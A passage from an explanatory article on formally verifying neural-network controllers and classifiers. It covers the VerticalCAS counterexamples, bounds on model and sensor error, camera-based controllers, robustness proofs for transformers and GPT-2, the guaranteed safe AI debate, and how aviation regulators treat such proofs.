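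The first row concerns the specification. τ falls from 25 to 15 during the ten seconds, so the proof ends 15 seconds before the aircraft meet. Until then, the aircraft are far apart horizontally, so flying within 100 feet of each other vertically is not a near-collision. The formula is therefore too strict at the start of the encounter and does not cover its end.

This strictness explains four of the five cases that CORA refuted. They start with a descent at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. At 25.5, the strongest permitted upward acceleration, 10.73 feet per second squared, gives

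h(2) = −129 + 2 · 25.5 − 2 · 10.73 = −99.5,

which violates the requirement whatever the network advises. These counterexamples reveal a fault in the requirement, not in the network.

A units error could do more damage. The published description lists advisories to climb at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and presumably should read feet per minute. In the model, the pilot stops accelerating once the climb rate complies with a repeated advisory. If someone copied the printed number into the model, the aircraft would never comply and would keep accelerating upwards. The separation would then look larger than it is, and a verifier would prove the formula as readily with this error as without it.

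The assumption about the pilot is also fragile. If the pilot in the proved case reacts one second late, h(1) can be −109.5. Even the strongest permitted acceleration then leads to h(2) = −95.4, so the property fails. Making the locally worst choice at every step also may not produce the worst outcome, because a milder acceleration now may cause the network to issue a worse advisory later. The full requirement covers every sequence of choices, up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them.

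### Model error, noise and the code around the network

Some of these premises can become part of the formula. Instead of x⁺ = g(x, π(x)), the verifier analyses

x⁺ = g(x, π(x + e)) + w,

for all sensor errors |e| ≤ ε and all model errors |w| ≤ ω. The proof then covers every plant and every sensor within these bounds.

For Example B, a model error w changes the loop to dx/dt = x³ − 2x + w. At x = 1 the right-hand side is −1 + w, and the case x = −1 is symmetric, so no run leaves [−1, 1] as long as |w| ≤ 1. A sensor error e has the same effect as w = −2e, so runs also stay in [−1, 1] for sensor errors up to 0.5 in magnitude. Convergence to 0 is less robust, because even a constant w of 0.1 moves the equilibrium to about 0.05.

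The bounds come from measurements, and the largest error seen so far may not be the largest possible. Suppose each reading has a one-in-a-million chance of a sensor error above ε. With one reading per second, the chance of at least one such error in ten hours can be as high as 3.6 percent, and the safety claim has to include this number.

Besides rounding, the deployed program must also match the verified one in how it processes the network's inputs and outputs. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a program has to subtract 10 from the network's output before passing it to the plant. If the deployed code omitted this step, it would run a different controller from the verified one. The spacecraft docking benchmark avoids this problem by building the scaling of inputs and outputs into the network as extra layers, so a proof about the network also covers the scaling.

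### Why cameras need a generative model

"No pedestrian is hit" is a statement about positions and speeds, but a network that processes camera images takes pixels as input. Writing the claim as an input-output rule would require a formula for the set of all images that show a pedestrian in the car's path, and nobody has such a formula. A program that correctly decided whether an image belongs to this set would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it in place of the network.

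The object-detection benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe starts from a given picture. It requires that after any small change to the pixels, the network still predicts at least one box for the same object with sufficient confidence. This property does not cover objects in other pictures.

Researchers get further by putting a generative model G in front of the network. G turns a description of the scene into an image. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the description consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers z between −0.8 and 0.8 for changes in the surroundings. The controller steers by the generated image, so the loop becomes

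x⁺ = g(x, π(G(x, z))).

The verifier now has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and it can treat z like any other disturbance. The benchmark task is to check whether the controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear function of these inputs. If it does, a tool for control loops can replace both networks with the linear function and the margin.

The new assumption is that for every picture the real camera takes in state x, some permitted z makes G(x, z) equal to that picture. Two numbers are unlikely to capture rain, low sun and an unfamiliar vehicle. Another benchmark uses one network to generate pictures of a car at a given distance and checks that a second network estimates this distance correctly. Since the two networks come from the same training process, they may share an error that the proof cannot reveal.

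A weaker assumption requires only that the real picture differ from some G(x, z) by at most δ per pixel, but the proof must then cover all pictures within that distance. Sampling can estimate how often real pictures meet this condition. If 3,000 randomly chosen pictures all do, the share of exceptions is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 30 pictures per second, that still allows an average of one exception every 33 seconds, and a sample taken in summer is weak evidence about pictures with snow.

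The MetaRoom benchmark for indoor object recognition computes its images from a dense 3D scan of a room. Geometry links the camera's position to the image, but the proof assumes that nothing in the room has changed since the scan.

### Robust test images and new images

A proof of local robustness shows that a network gives the same answer for every input in a small cube around one test image. A new photograph will almost never lie in such a cube. Moving the camera just enough to shift a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by their full range, while the cubes typically allow changes of only 1/255 to 8/255 of that range. The proof also does not show that the answer is correct, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

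Many such proofs together support a statistical claim about unseen inputs. For the narrower CIFAR-10 classifier, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04 percent of the 10,000 test images. If new images come from the same source as the test images, the verifier should be able to certify about 65 to 67 percent of them. This estimate rests on sampling and does not identify which images are safe. During operation, a verifier could check that the answer is constant around a new picture, but not that the answer is correct, because the correct label is unknown.

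### Transformers and language models

Even "nearby inputs" are hard to define for text, because words do not vary continuously. Language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an *embedding*, and most verifiers let this vector vary instead.

The sentence-classification instances at VNN-COMP concern safety filters, for example one that recognizes when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts the sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, and the verified network, which has about 4,000 parameters, only classifies this embedding. The proof covers a box around the embeddings of automatically generated variants of a sentence. Another paraphrase may fall outside the box, the box may contain sentences with a different meaning, and the proof does not cover the language model.

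Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply variable quantities by each other. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the field as "at a very early stage". They bound each product from below by two linear functions, L₁ and L₂, the larger of which equals L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁). The verifier can therefore use L₁ + α(L₂ − L₁) as a lower bound and tune the slope α between 0 and 1, as it does for ordinary ReLUs. Setting α = 1/2 gives the average that Vertovec and colleagues used for barrier functions. Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten sentiment classifiers, up to the compressed language model TinyBERT. They checked whether the predicted sentiment stays the same when the embeddings of selected words move slightly. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies zonotopes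 to synonym substitution, targeting gender bias and toxicity detection.

The largest model with detailed results is from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds how far the output of a single attention head in GPT-2 small can move in a chosen direction. It uses an extension of semidefinite programming that can also represent exponentials, and its bounds are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. Ataei also proves that the exact problem is NP-hard even for two tokens if all embeddings vary in boxes, but efficiently solvable if the tokens come from a list of substitutions. The second result is encouraging because real changes to a text are substitutions. However, GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a bound on one of them does not determine what the model writes.

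In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse all of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and certify that its next token stays the same under tiny changes to the embeddings. The changes they consider realistic to certify, 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result does not cover replacing even one word. The calculation also relies on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. They call the results sound, and a search of 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no counterexamples. But sampling can miss the largest error, so the results are strong evidence rather than a proof.

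The first-layer analysis does not need the sampled estimate. It distinguishes two heads that earlier research had assigned the same role, detecting repeated names. Under changes of 0.0005, the method proved that one head kept its main focus in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) conclude that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they verify single layers instead. They bound how far a layer can deviate from the simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. Combining these proofs across layers would require each layer's outputs to lie within the input set assumed for the next layer. Ladner and Althoff build their input sets from sampled paraphrases, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the sets are about five times too small for this.

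Better verifiers would not be enough, because language models are often not robust to synonyms. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21 percent of the cases Ladner and Althoff tested. Duong, Le and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, proposed ZonoGPT in September 2026 as a step towards verifying larger GPT models. Such tools may extend robustness proofs, but there is no formula for "harmful answer", just as there is none for "picture of a pedestrian".

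### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out *guaranteed safe AI*, a research programme that aims to supply the missing premises systematically. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability. In the VerticalCAS case, the world model consists of the equations for h, v and τ together with the assumptions about the pilot.

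Tegmark and Omohundro had argued for this direction in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Even an AI far more capable than people cannot do what is mathematically impossible, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People could therefore let an untrusted AI search for a program and its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that AI can translate what a network has learned into ordinary code, so that people would not need to verify a large network directly.

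Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so their value depends on how well those symbols model the physical world. Nobody can model in enough detail what a new DNA sequence will do in a human body, or measure the body's state precisely enough to begin modeling it. Dickson adds that a guarantee about a physical device needs repeated inspection, because devices change and people can tamper with them.

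However, the programme can use an inexact world model. The model can leave some behaviour open, as the errors w and e do above, provided that it includes whatever really happens. In Example B, the safety proof holds for any model error up to 1. In VerticalCAS, the property becomes false when the model allows for one second of delay. The approach works only if a model broad enough to include reality is still narrow enough to exclude the harm. Engineers can often build such models for machines with a few well-understood variables. There is no comparable model for the effect of a DNA sequence on a body, or of a conversation on a person.

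In 2024 the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its director. AI has made verification tools much easier to build, as Vibecheck shows. This answers doubts about whether anyone can produce the proofs in time, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection about modelling.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation regulators already accept proofs as evidence for conventional software. The standard DO-333, from 2011, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify the method's soundness and its assumptions. For VerticalCAS, they would have to justify the assumption that pilots react immediately.

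Engineers also cannot trace a single weight in a learned component to a requirement, as they can with a line of ordinary code. The European aviation safety agency EASA therefore asks for *learning assurance*, which includes evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished network. In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a study of how proofs could provide part of this evidence. Its example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor data.

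Collins has contributed three networks for this task to VNN-COMP, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. One kind of property limits how much the estimate can change when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 percent. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when the inputs shift by 5 to 20 percent. Both apply only around given data points, whereas a third kind requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

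Regulators are still developing the rules for learned components. EASA's March 2024 concept paper is non-binding guidance that treats formal methods as one possible way to meet its objectives. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.
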